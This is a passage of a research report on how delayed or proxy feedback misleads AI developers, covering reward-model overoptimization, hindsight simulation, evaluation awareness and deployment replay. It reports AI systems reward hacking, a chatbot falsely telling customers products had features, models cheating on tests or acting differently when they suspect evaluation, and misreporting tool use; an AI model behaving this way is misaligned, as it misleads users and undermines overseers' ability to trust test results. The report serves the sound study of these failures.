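When development and corrections speed up but feedback does not, each full swing in the error takes about 15 months and is nearly twice as large as the one before. The error never settles at 4, although corrections would still cancel the drift at that level.

The developer can choose a different k, but the loop is stable only if k stays below π/(2T), so the settled error is always more than 2dT/π. With a delay of 4 months, this lower limit is about 2.5 points for a drift of 1 and 5.1 for a drift of 2. If development doubles the drift and the delay stays the same, the limit doubles too.

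The equation leaves out several things, most importantly that a sensible developer remembers the fixes already made and allows for those whose results are not in yet. It also treats the error as a single number that the developer eventually measures accurately, which is optimistic if the proxy is invalid. It includes no random noise, and it lets the swings grow forever, whereas a real developer would at some point stop and investigate.

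Assuming a single fixed delay is also pessimistic. *Optimal linear stability condition for scalar differential equations with distributed delay* (Bernard and Crauste, 2014) proves that if a loop is stable with a fixed delay, it is also stable when delays vary around the same average. Learning systems can also be designed to tolerate delay. *Delay-Adaptive Learning in Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (Blanchet, Xu and Zhou, 2020) modifies two standard algorithms to cope with rewards that arrive after random delays. The relation between choices and rewards stays fixed in that setting, so old results are still informative when they arrive. Old results are less likely to be informative for a developer that keeps replacing its models.

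The equation is therefore a reason to expect overshoot when a developer treats late signals as current, but it is not evidence that AI developers do this.

### A fast reward that pointed the wrong way

*When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) describes several of these difficulties in a real marketing system. The system was a contextual bandit, which repeatedly chooses among options based on the user's situation and learns from the results. It picked one of about five push notifications for each user. The company wanted conversions, such as purchases or bookings, within 30 days, but that was too slow for training, so the system learned from a same-day signal instead.

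Lee and colleagues propose five checks before anyone trusts such a system:

1. Do the messages that earn more of the fast reward also lead to more conversions? It is not enough that users with a higher reward convert more often.
2. Does choosing a message for each user beat sending everyone the same good message?
3. How quickly can the system learn from the reward? Replaying old data step by step helps here, because a reward that shows up for only a tenth of messages teaches slowly even if it favours the right ones.
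4. Are the confidence intervals honest? With five messages sent at random, a new policy agrees with the logged choice only about a fifth of the time, so estimates of its value are noisy.
5. How long will it take to get a trustworthy result?

For the last check they add up three waits:

time to significance ≈ reward delay + updates needed / updates per day + time for the outcome to mature

This is the same calculation as for rare failures, with the reward delay added. Lee and colleagues point out that more traffic makes smaller effects detectable but does not shorten the minimum wait. In their simulations, a 14-day reward delay prevented the system from converging within 60 days.

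The same-day signal failed the first check. Users who showed it were more likely to convert, but across the five messages its rank correlation with conversions was about −0.80. The messages that did best on the same day tended to do worst over the month, as in the surrogate paradox. Counting the reward over a longer window made the correlation positive.

A correlation across five messages is weak evidence. Lee and colleagues report a wide confidence interval for it and call the case an anecdote, and shuffling five items at random produces a rank correlation of −0.8 or lower about 7% of the time. Their simulation is clearer because they knew the truth in advance. In the simulation, the fast reward had a correlation with the outcome of 0.77 across users but −1.0 across messages, and a system that maximised the fast reward did 50% worse than random choice. An AI developer checking approval ratings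 this way has to compare models rather than conversations, so five releases give it only five data points.

The company later deployed a new system with a reward chosen using these checks, and kept sending random messages in 10% of cases. The random data suggested that a one-day reward would have promoted messages that ranked in the middle or at the bottom after 25 days. But the new system did not improve the overall business result. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the messages being too similar in the group that produced most of the conversions. They did not randomly assign users to the old or new reward, so there is no direct evidence that changing it helped.

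### Whether developers can shorten the wait

Platforms that cannot wait for long-run results use leading indicators, staged releases and held-back comparison groups. Only the leading indicators shorten the wait for information about an outcome.

A good leading indicator eases almost all the problems described above. If a signal after 10 days can replace an outcome after 90, the developer sees rare failures sooner, harm has less time to accumulate, and the correction loop has a shorter delay. The model responsible may also still be in use when the signal arrives. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool (2023)* reports encouraging results from 200 experiments at Netflix, where predictions from two weeks of data led to the same launch decision as two months of data about 95% of the time.

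The 95% is less impressive than it looks, however. Compared with the decisions at two months, the early predictions had 79% precision and 65% recall, so about a fifth of the launches they recommended were mistakes, and they missed about a third of the changes worth launching. If all these figures refer to the same decisions, only about one experiment in ten justified a launch, and never launching anything would have been right about 90% of the time.

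According to Sigerson and colleagues, most workshop participants thought long-run effects rarely have the opposite sign from short-run ones. The exceptions include changes to content quality. When Facebook removed some quality rules from the ranking of posts for a random group of users, the group was more active after one month and less active after two years. Flattery from an AI assistant seems more like clickbait than an ordinary website change, since people may enjoy it at first and regret it later.

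Acting on an indicator can also make it a poor predictor. One participant described a platform that finds a link between engagement at seven days and at 60 days, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Seven-day engagement rises but no longer predicts 60-day engagement well. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment" for evaluating surrogates, so the developer still has to wait for some of the real outcomes.

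Staged release limits accumulated harm by exposing fewer people at first. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) describes the practice at LinkedIn, where a typical change went through four stages of about six days each. The early stages were meant to limit damage, and accurate measurement came later, usually with half of the users on the new version. A release of about 24 days is long enough to catch a broken feature, but if the outcome takes 90 days to observe, everyone would have the new model before the first outcomes were known.

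The developer could instead keep a new model at 5% of users for the full 120 days. In the earlier example, this would reduce failures from 12,000 to 600. But 120 days is longer than some developers take to build the next model, and a small release provides fewer runs in which to find a rare failure. Xu and colleagues warn that this kind of caution can even increase the damage. In their example, a two-week test with 10% of users fails to detect a change that lowers revenue by 1%, and loses more money than a two-day test with 50% of users that would have detected it.

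A developer can better attribute a change in outcomes to a new model if it randomly keeps some users on the old one. New tools and market crashes then affect both groups, so a later difference between them is good evidence about the models. Xu and colleagues mention holding back about 5% of users, usually for more than a month. The developer still has to wait the full 90 days for outcomes, and small groups make rare failures harder to study. If 5% of the 1,000 followed-up runs a day come from the old model, collecting 30,000 old-model runs takes 600 days. A developer that releases four models in 120 days also needs a separate group for each model whose effect it wants to isolate.

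People may also refuse to stay in the comparison group. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up developers by randomly forbidding AI on some of their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also reduced participation. It considers the resulting estimate unreliable. Staying on last year's model is a smaller sacrifice than giving up AI altogether, but it becomes harder to accept as newer models improve.

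## Training experiments on whether proxies keep tracking their targets

A developer with a product in use sees proxy scores every day but real outcomes late, if at all. Researchers can avoid the wait by choosing a target they can score on demand, training a model on the proxy alone, and recording both scores throughout training, so that any divergence is easy to see. However, such targets usually differ from the slow outcomes that developers care about.

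### A reward model as the gold standard

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran an early and influential experiment of this kind at OpenAI. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score of its answers as training went on.

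The experiments used two optimisation methods. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers from the language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the model itself. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising.

Simple curves fit the gold score well:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

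Here d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures drift from the original model. Roughly, α is how fast the gold score improves early on, and β is how fast the proxy's errors reduce that improvement.

With best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). For invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at about 1,400 sampled answers. If β is 0.25, it comes at about 150. A slightly worse proxy can therefore greatly reduce how much selection is safe, and a developer who sees only the proxy score would not know where the peak was.

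Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and the curve then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mostly to answers that differ from those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep scoring longer answers higher after extra length stops helping. Random noise in the proxy would not explain the fall, because under standard assumptions it only makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score.

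Larger proxies and more data both helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Penalising drift from the original model ended the drift sooner, much as stopping training early would have, but did not make the proxy more reliable. Gao and colleagues also compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the original model for both. This is mildly reassuring about more capable models, but the comparison covers only two sizes.

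They also worked out what should happen if developers periodically train a new proxy on fresh feedback. Suppose the model covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new proxy for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

d(α − β log d + β log k)

The benefit of refreshing is βd log k, where k is the number of refreshes, so each doubling of k adds βd log 2 to the gold score. If a developer trains twice as fast but fresh feedback arrives at its old pace, k halves and the gold score drops by the same amount. Gao and colleagues did not test the formula, and they expect it to break down when the stages become very short.

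The main limitation is that the gold standard was itself a model, so the results could not show any gap between its scores and what people want. The proxies and the gold model were all built on GPT-3, so they may have shared mistakes that human raters would not make. Gao and colleagues add that their language models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

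The rise and fall can also occur without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites work by Rafailov and colleagues that found it when developers trained a language model directly on people's preferences.

### Checking a proxy against an expert during training

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained a model against a proxy, checked whether an expert still thought the results were improving, collected new feedback from the expert, updated the proxy and continued training.

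The experiments used two tasks without clear right answers. In one, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for alignment research and planned the best first experiment. The "expert" was a stronger model (Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans) that wrote a detailed critique and then gave a score out of 100. The proxy grader was a copy of the model being trained.

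Ye and Benton first trained directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 of them. This raised the expert's score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They treated these gains as the most training could achieve and measured each other method by the share of the gain it recovered.

Training against the unimproved proxy recovered 8% for stories and 39% for plans. In both cases the expert's score rose, then fell within a few hundred training steps. Even these results required Ye and Benton to collect the expert's scores every 50 to 100 steps to know when to stop.

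#### How they measured agreement

For each request, the model writes several answers. An answer's "advantage" is its score minus the average score for that request. Ye and Benton correlated the proxy's advantages with the expert's separately for each request, then averaged the correlations.

The researchers used advantages because their training algorithm learns only from differences between answers to the same request. A proxy therefore does damage if it scores the wrong story higher, but not if it gives every story ten points too many.

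There is also a mathematical reason to track agreement. Suppose a small training step makes each answer more or less likely in proportion to its proxy advantage. Then

change in average expert score ≈ η × average of (expert score × proxy advantage)

where η is the size of the step. If the expert tends to give higher scores to the answers that the proxy prefers, the right-hand side is positive and the expert's average score should go up.

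Measuring the correlation cleanly took on the order of 1,000 expert scores, whereas Ye and Benton used only 100 to check whether the expert's average score had dropped. Detecting a drop is more important, but this check detects it only after over-optimisation has happened. They found over-optimisation hard to reverse, so a developer who finds a drop would probably have to go back to an earlier version of the model. The correlation is more useful for choosing a proxy before training. Among proxies made in similar ways, those with a higher correlation at the start usually led to better results.

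#### Why agreement falls

Agreement fell during training, and it fell faster for proxies that were easier to exploit. This is probably because the model began to write answers unlike those on which the proxy had been accurate. Training may also remove the easy distinctions. Once every story is coherent, the graders can no longer agree by marking down the incoherent ones, and they are more likely to disagree about the differences that remain.

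A follow-up experiment supports the first explanation. Ye and Benton took proxies from successive rounds of feedback and restarted Qwen3-8B's training with each one. The proxies agreed with the expert about equally well on answers close to the original model's, but after several hundred training steps, those from later rounds agreed with the expert better. Training with the second- and third-round proxies recovered the full gain, while training with the first, which had learned only from the original model's stories, did not.

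A developer who compared these proxies before training would have had little reason to prefer one to another, because the difference appeared only on answers produced after training began. The later proxies had also learned from more expert feedback in total, so the fresh examples may not account for the whole improvement.

#### How much expert feedback it took

Ye and Benton tried two ways of updating the proxy. The one that needed fewer resources was to change its instructions, for example by giving it a marking guide based on ten of the expert's critiques. For stories, this recovered up to 35% of the gain with about 3,000 expert scores, roughly a fiftieth of the number used in direct training. Nearly all the improvement came before the second marking guide. For plans, the guides did no better than the original instructions.

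Most of the 3,000 scores went into comparing candidate guides and checking for over-optimisation, not into writing the guides. A developer who plans only for the feedback the proxy learns from would therefore run out of feedback early.

Retraining the proxy to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores worked much better:

| Task and setting | Expert scores at the start | New scores per refresh | Training steps between refreshes | Share of gain recovered |
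|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, heavy | 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 100% |
| Stories, light | 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | about 80% |
| Stories, lightest | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | about 80% |
| Plans, heavy | 6,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 100% |
| Plans, light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 250 | 100% |

The initial batch had to be large because retraining on a small one made agreement worse than not retraining. With enough feedback, Ye and Benton recovered the full gain using a third as many expert scores as direct training for stories and a tenth as many for plans.

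The written critiques mattered a great deal. When Ye and Benton trained a proxy to predict only the expert's numbers, using as much data as in the heavy setting, each refresh raised agreement sharply, but the model over-optimised within 200 steps every time. A proxy that learned from the critiques alone did as well as one that learned from both critiques and numbers. This would help with human experts, who may find it easier to explain what is wrong with a plan than to score it consistently.

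#### Why positive agreement was not enough

In some later rounds, the expert's score fell although the correlation between expert and proxy was positive. This can happen when the correlation is averaged over requests. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 on one request, where the expert thinks all the answers are about equally good and its scores have a standard deviation of 1. On a second request, the correlation is −0.2 and the expert's scores have a standard deviation of 10. The average correlation is 0.2, but the expected change in the expert's score on each request depends on the correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of the expert's scores. If the proxy's advantages have a standard deviation of 1, that product is 0.6 for the first request and −2 for the second, so the expert's average score should fall.

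Averaging does not explain all of Ye and Benton's results. They also estimated the change in the expert's score directly from the training updates, without using the average correlation. This estimate too was nearly always positive, even while the score was falling. It was negative at one point around step 560, but the score fell much more than estimated.

The likely problem is that the formula describes a very small training step that only makes existing answers more or less common. A real step changes many answers at once and can produce new kinds of failure. Ye and Benton suggest that incoherence, made-up facts and excessive length can make scores collapse suddenly, whereas improvements come gradually. In one run, the expert's score dropped sharply around step 700, when the stories became extremely long and began switching between languages. Agreement measured on earlier stories could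 not have reflected that failure.

#### Scarce feedback and late feedback

Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks. The expert, Opus 4.1, was also noisy. When it graded the same story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. As in Gao and colleagues' experiment, a model stood in for people, so the experiment did not measure whether human readers would have liked the stories better.

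The most important limitation for this report's question is that the expert always answered immediately. The experiment studies scarce feedback, and delayed feedback may be harder to deal with. The instructions asked for plans that a researcher could carry out in about a week, so the real test of a plan would be what someone learned by carrying it out, but the expert judged the plans without anyone doing so.

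Human experts would also take much longer to grade. If a person needed 20 minutes to judge a plan, the 1,500 scores for one refresh in the light setting would take 500 hours, or more than a working week for a team of ten. Training would have to pause or continue against a proxy that was becoming less reliable.

### Automatic detectors

A detector for reward hacking could reduce the need for expert checks. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) built six such detectors and tested them on games, simulated robots and other small environments. Some check for impossible scores, sudden jumps in reward, odd sequences of actions, or tampering with the code that calculates the reward. Another raises an alarm when the correlation between proxy reward and true reward drops more than 0.5 below its expected level.

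Three human experts labelled 2,156 training episodes for comparison. In these episodes, 78.4% of the detectors' alarms were correct (precision), and the detectors caught 81.7% of real cases (recall). For another 13,091 episodes without expert labels, Shihab and colleagues counted an episode as a case when at least three detectors flagged it. They acknowledge that this is circular as evidence of accuracy.

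Precision would be lower where exploitation is rare. If exploitation occurred in 20% of the labelled episodes, the reported figures imply that the detectors raised false alarms in about 6% of normal episodes. If the same detectors monitored a system where 1% of episodes involved exploitation, only about one alarm in eight would be correct. Three of the 15 environments were designed to provoke exploitation, so the test may well have contained more of it than ordinary training does.

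Two of the six detectors also need the true reward, which a computer can calculate immediately in a game but which would arrive half a year late for the savings advice. The other four do not need it, but they detect strange behaviour, and the conversation about the house deposit was polite and ordinary.

### Judging advice after a simulated outcome

The experiments so far used targets that someone could judge from the answer alone. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies advice whose value depends on what happens after the user acts on it. It compares ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback with "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation", in which the evaluator sees a simulated outcome before rating the advice.

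Liang and colleagues created three simulated advice services, for shopping, restaurants and university courses. In the shopping task, a customer chooses among three products and wants one with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot can see the table of true features and prices, so the customer has to ask about them. Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model from Meta, played both the customer and the evaluator, and the researchers trained smaller Llama models to be the chatbot. They collected 11,000 comparisons for each task.

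The benefit to the customer, which they call "true utility", has an exact definition:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the product lacks the feature
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid

A customer who pays $500 for a suitable television when another suitable one costs $400 gets 0.8.

With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily during training while true utility fell, eventually below zero. The chatbot had learned to say that products met the customer's needs when they did not. In one example, it claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. The same pattern appeared in the restaurant and course tasks.

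With simulated hindsight, the customer made a choice, learned whether the product had the feature, and only then rated the service. Satisfaction and true utility now rose together. In the television example, the chatbot trained this way truthfully said that none of the options had 8K resolution.

#### The human study

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people recruited online. They randomly assigned half to the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half to the one trained with hindsight. Participants asked about products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then found out whether the product met their requirement, gave a second rating, and chose whether to keep or return it.

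| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings differed by only 0.05, which is well within chance with 100 people in each group. A company that compared the two chatbots by customer ratings would have found no reason to prefer either, yet people who used the first did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. Prentice's condition for a surrogate clearly looks false here.

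The immediate rating also did not correlate significantly with true utility among people who used the first chatbot, though it did among those who used the second. How informative a rating is can therefore depend on how developers trained the model being rated.

The study did not include the original, untrained chatbot, so the evidence that training on immediate feedback made the advice worse comes from the simulations. The purchases were part of an online exercise, and participants learned the result within minutes. People spending their own money might have questioned the chatbot more carefully or regretted a bad purchase more.

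The damage seems to have extended somewhat beyond shopping. Liang and colleagues trained models only on the shopping task, then ran standard tests of truthfulness, flattery and privacy. On one group of tests, the average score for avoiding made-up facts was 0.44 for the original model, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight. The drop after immediate feedback is very small, so the harm from it is less well supported than the improvement from hindsight.

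#### One proxy in place of another

RLHS simulates outcomes, so it still uses predictions in place of real ones. Liang and colleagues answer that the source of the prediction matters. An immediate rating reflects what the user expects after talking to the assistant, and the assistant can raise that expectation by giving better advice or by making the user too optimistic. A separate simulator can predict the outcome without reading the conversation, so persuasive wording doesn't affect its prediction. The researchers argue that the method therefore works even when the simulator makes mistakes, because the assistant gains nothing by trying to distort the simulator's predictions.

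This addresses the problem of flattery well, but a simulator can be wrong in other ways, and an assistant can benefit from its mistakes without influencing them. For example, if the simulator overestimates how long cheap laptops last, training will favour an assistant that recommends them. The shopping task hardly tested what happens when outcomes are difficult to predict, because the simulator only had to compare a product with a list of known features.

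The amount of hindsight also matters, because a buyer who learns that the television has 8K resolution may not learn that another suitable one was cheaper. Liang and colleagues also trained with an "oracle" version that gives the evaluator full information, which no developer could provide for most real decisions.

Simulated hindsight might still help in the earlier savings example. Nobody can predict what technology shares will be worth in six months, but a reasonable simulator would show the fund losing a quarter of its value in some runs. An evaluator who saw this would probably object to putting the whole house deposit into the fund. Here the simulator only has to produce a realistic range of outcomes, which is easier than predicting the one that will happen. Checking whether the range is realistic would still require real outcomes, at least from the past.

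Liang and colleagues say that a simple simulation may not be enough when an outcome depends on a long chain of events. They propose simulations that change as the user's situation changes, and leave these to future work.

### Proposals for slower feedback

Developers could instead ask real people to rate a conversation again later. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, propose a browser extension called BITE that does this. BITE asks the user for a rating after a chatbot conversation about a topic such as travel, shopping or homework. When the user later opens an email that seems related, such as a hotel booking, BITE asks whether they would now rate the conversation differently.

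Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, 71 of which received both an immediate and a later rating, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them. One participant had relied on a chatbot's description of a workplace policy and confidently repeated it to colleagues, then learned that the policy was no longer in force, which an immediate rating could not have reflected.

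The pilot is weak evidence of a general decline in trust. The decline had a p-value of 0.045, but Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested five kinds of rating, and the other four did not change significantly. With five independent tests, there is a 23% chance that at least one p-value will fall below 0.05 by luck. The 71 pairs also came from only eight people, and more than two-thirds of the recorded conversations were about homework.

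Gebreegziabher and colleagues did not train a model on the later ratings or measure objective outcomes. They say they cannot tell whether people's later judgements were more accurate or were biased by hindsight. An email is also only a rough sign that something relevant has happened. The pilot shows that some delayed ratings can be collected, but it is unknown whether training on them would improve a model's advice.

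Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want companies to go further and offer an optional mode trained and evaluated for users' long-term well-being. They cite an overly flattering update that OpenAI withdrew, and a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily followed personal advice from AI but were no better off for it. In the proposed mode, an assistant could challenge a user's plans if it explained why, and the user could overrule it.

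If someone is happier after three months of conversations, it is hard to know which replies helped. Researchers call this problem credit assignment. Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of training signal, each requiring more resources than the last. The first would score each reply for qualities that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone consider another person's point of view. The second would use a model to predict the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation. The third would compare whole conversations by how much people later regretted them. Only the third uses outcomes directly, and it requires the longest wait.

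The model that predicts outcomes could bring back a problem from the theory of flawed rewards, where an agent stays in a promising state because it earns reward for being there. Anderson and colleagues mention a known remedy called potential-based shaping. If Φ is the estimated promise of a situation and γ is a discount factor of at most 1, the assistant receives an extra reward of

γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

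The agent earns a shaping reward when its situation becomes more promising, but has to give it back when the situation gets worse. With a positive Φ, staying in the same situation earns nothing extra, so an AI therapist could not keep collecting this reward by repeating the same small success. Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so it speeds up learning without giving the agent a new goal. The developer still has to define the long-term reward and eventually observe it. As Anderson and colleagues acknowledge, shaping helps with credit assignment but cannot settle what the assistant should aim for.

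Anderson and colleagues trained no model and report no outcome data of their own. They accept that long-term follow-ups would be noisy and could threaten users' privacy, so they propose voluntary surveys that collect as little information as possible. They would use the answers first to evaluate models and later, if the answers prove valid, to train them. But people who stop using an assistant after bad advice may be the least likely to answer a survey three months later.

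## Comparing test results with behaviour in use and with later audits

In the training experiments, researchers could score the target whenever they wanted. A developer preparing a real release usually can't, but it can check afterwards whether its tests were right by comparing a model's test results with the same model's behaviour in real use. It can also do a re-audit, scoring an old, unchanged model again with newer tests.

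### How often models recognise a test

Test results can differ from behaviour in use because of evaluation awareness. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, measured this awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test or from real use. One monitor searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and another looked for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about the oversight process.

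| | Real ChatGPT use | Tests for scheming | Tests for reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript judged to be a test | 5.4% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions being in an alignment test | 0.018% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

The model could identify nearly every test when asked, but it said so in far fewer of its own transcripts. Counting such statements could therefore miss many cases where the model recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also warns that these counts may be unreliable. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its own models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers currently believe.

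However, a model that can identify a test when asked may not check for one while it works. Williams and colleagues' detector had instructions to look for signs of a test, and it relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

Some developers count how often a model mentions being in a test, as a rough check on their tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model Beam does this during safety evaluations and during ordinary use. The rates were similar except in tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules. The similarity is mildly reassuring, but this comparison would not reveal a model that recognised the tests without mentioning them.

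### Warnings in tests and in real use

Awareness matters for alignment proxies only if it changes behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen studied this with agents that encounter a warning, restriction or obstacle partway through a long task. They compared how well six models respected warnings in a test with how well they did in similar situations from real use. Infobae reports that the real cases came from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

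All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real cases, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, they mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, so they sometimes mistook real work for a test.

These results suggest that models behave worse when they think they are being tested, the opposite of what people commonly fear. Hsu and Arnesen explain that the models often misunderstood what the test was for. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of attempts where they thought it was about resisting prompt injection. The overall success rate was 46.1%.

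Prompt injection hides malicious instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page or a file. To resist it, an agent should ignore instructions from untrusted sources. If the agent mistakes a genuine warning for a planted instruction, it may ignore the warning as a precaution.

The difference between 61.3% and 22.8% does not prove this explanation, because the clearest warnings may have been both easier to respect and easier to recognise as the point of the test. Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment in which they changed what the models knew. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference to its success, but telling it the correct purpose raised its success substantially, and telling it the wrong purpose lowered it. This is much better evidence that what an agent believes about the purpose of a test affects its behaviour.

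It is still uncertain how much of the gap this explains. The test cases only roughly matched the real cases, so the real warnings may have been easier to respect.

Other models have shown the more familiar pattern of behaving better when told they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test with a tempting shortcut, in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative and chose this line because it had looked the most revealing in earlier tests, so its effect may not be typical.

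In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when its reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation, and in 39% when it did not. But awareness of being evaluated did not seem to affect outcomes systematically. In one case, a model reasoned that refusing might be right, then decided that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and poured.

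The direction of the error depends on the model and on what it infers the tester wants, so a developer cannot correct for the error by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

### Right ranking, wrong rate

OpenAI draws a second conclusion from the warnings study: models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use. This is compatible with the large gaps, because a test can rank models correctly while misstating how often each one fails. Here is an invented example:

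| | Success in the test | Success in real use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 65% | 35 points |
| Model B | 45% | 70% | 25 points |
| Model C | 60% | 80% | 20 points |

A developer using the test to choose which model to release would correctly pick C. But suppose company policy allows a release only if the model ignores fewer than a quarter of warnings. C ignores 40% of warnings in the test, so the policy would block its release, although it ignores only 20% in real use. The test also exaggerates the improvement from A to C, which is 30 points in the test and 15 in real use.

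A model might cheat less when it notices it is being tested, which could reverse the bias. The developer could then release a model that fails too often, even if the ranking is correct.

The evidence about ranking is weaker than the evidence about the gaps. OpenAI's summary does not quantify the tendency, and with only six models, even a rank correlation of 0.77 would arise by chance about 5% of the time. The gaps also varied by 27 points, which is enough to reverse a ranking. If one model leads another by 20 points in the test, but their gaps are 10.2 and 37.4 points respectively, the first will be about 7 points behind in real use.

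These uncertainties make it hard to interpret a steady score. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's review of OpenAI's system card, discusses a new model that showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor but performed similarly on most alignment tests. thezvi expects tests to become more misleading and the challenges to grow, and so takes similar scores to mean that developers are losing ground. This worry is reasonable if awareness raises scores. But if the newer model more often mistakes the purpose of a test, as happened with the warnings, the same score could hide an improvement.

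Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI is starting to directly track the gap between test results and behaviour in use. But a developer can only measure this gap for a new model after people have started using it, so before release the developer has to assume the gap will be similar to those of earlier models.

### Replaying real conversations

One way to reduce the gap between test results and behaviour in use is OpenAI's deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues take a large random sample of anonymised conversations, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders then label the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content that breaks the rules or deception about the use of software tools.

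The share of test replies labelled with a given misbehaviour forecasts how often that misbehaviour will occur after release. Once the model is in use, the same graders check its real replies, so the developer can check the forecast. This is a considerable advantage over an ordinary test score, which does not predict a particular rate.

Replay also reduced evaluation awareness. A detector classified 5.4% of GPT-5.2's real conversations as tests, and 5.1% of replayed ones.

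#### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, although they had updated their method after the model's release. They also made forecasts in hindsight for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Across the 60 forecasts, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

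That correlation is less impressive than it sounds. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, so even a forecast of no change can produce a high correlation. Williams and colleagues compared their replay method with a no-change forecast for GPT-5.4. Replay was more accurate for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the planned statistical test found no overall advantage.

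Replay was more useful when behaviour had changed. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate had risen or fallen by a factor of at least 1.5, it beat the no-change forecast in 8 of 11 cases. It also predicted the direction of large changes correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of prompts that had caused trouble in the past. Developers most need to know about these cases, but nobody knows before release which rates will change.

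#### How replay can fail

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", where a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

To find the cause of such errors, they had GPT-5.4 continue conversations people had already had with it. The model and the conversations now matched real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the artificial environment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect a mismatch in how they generated the replies and say they have since fixed it.

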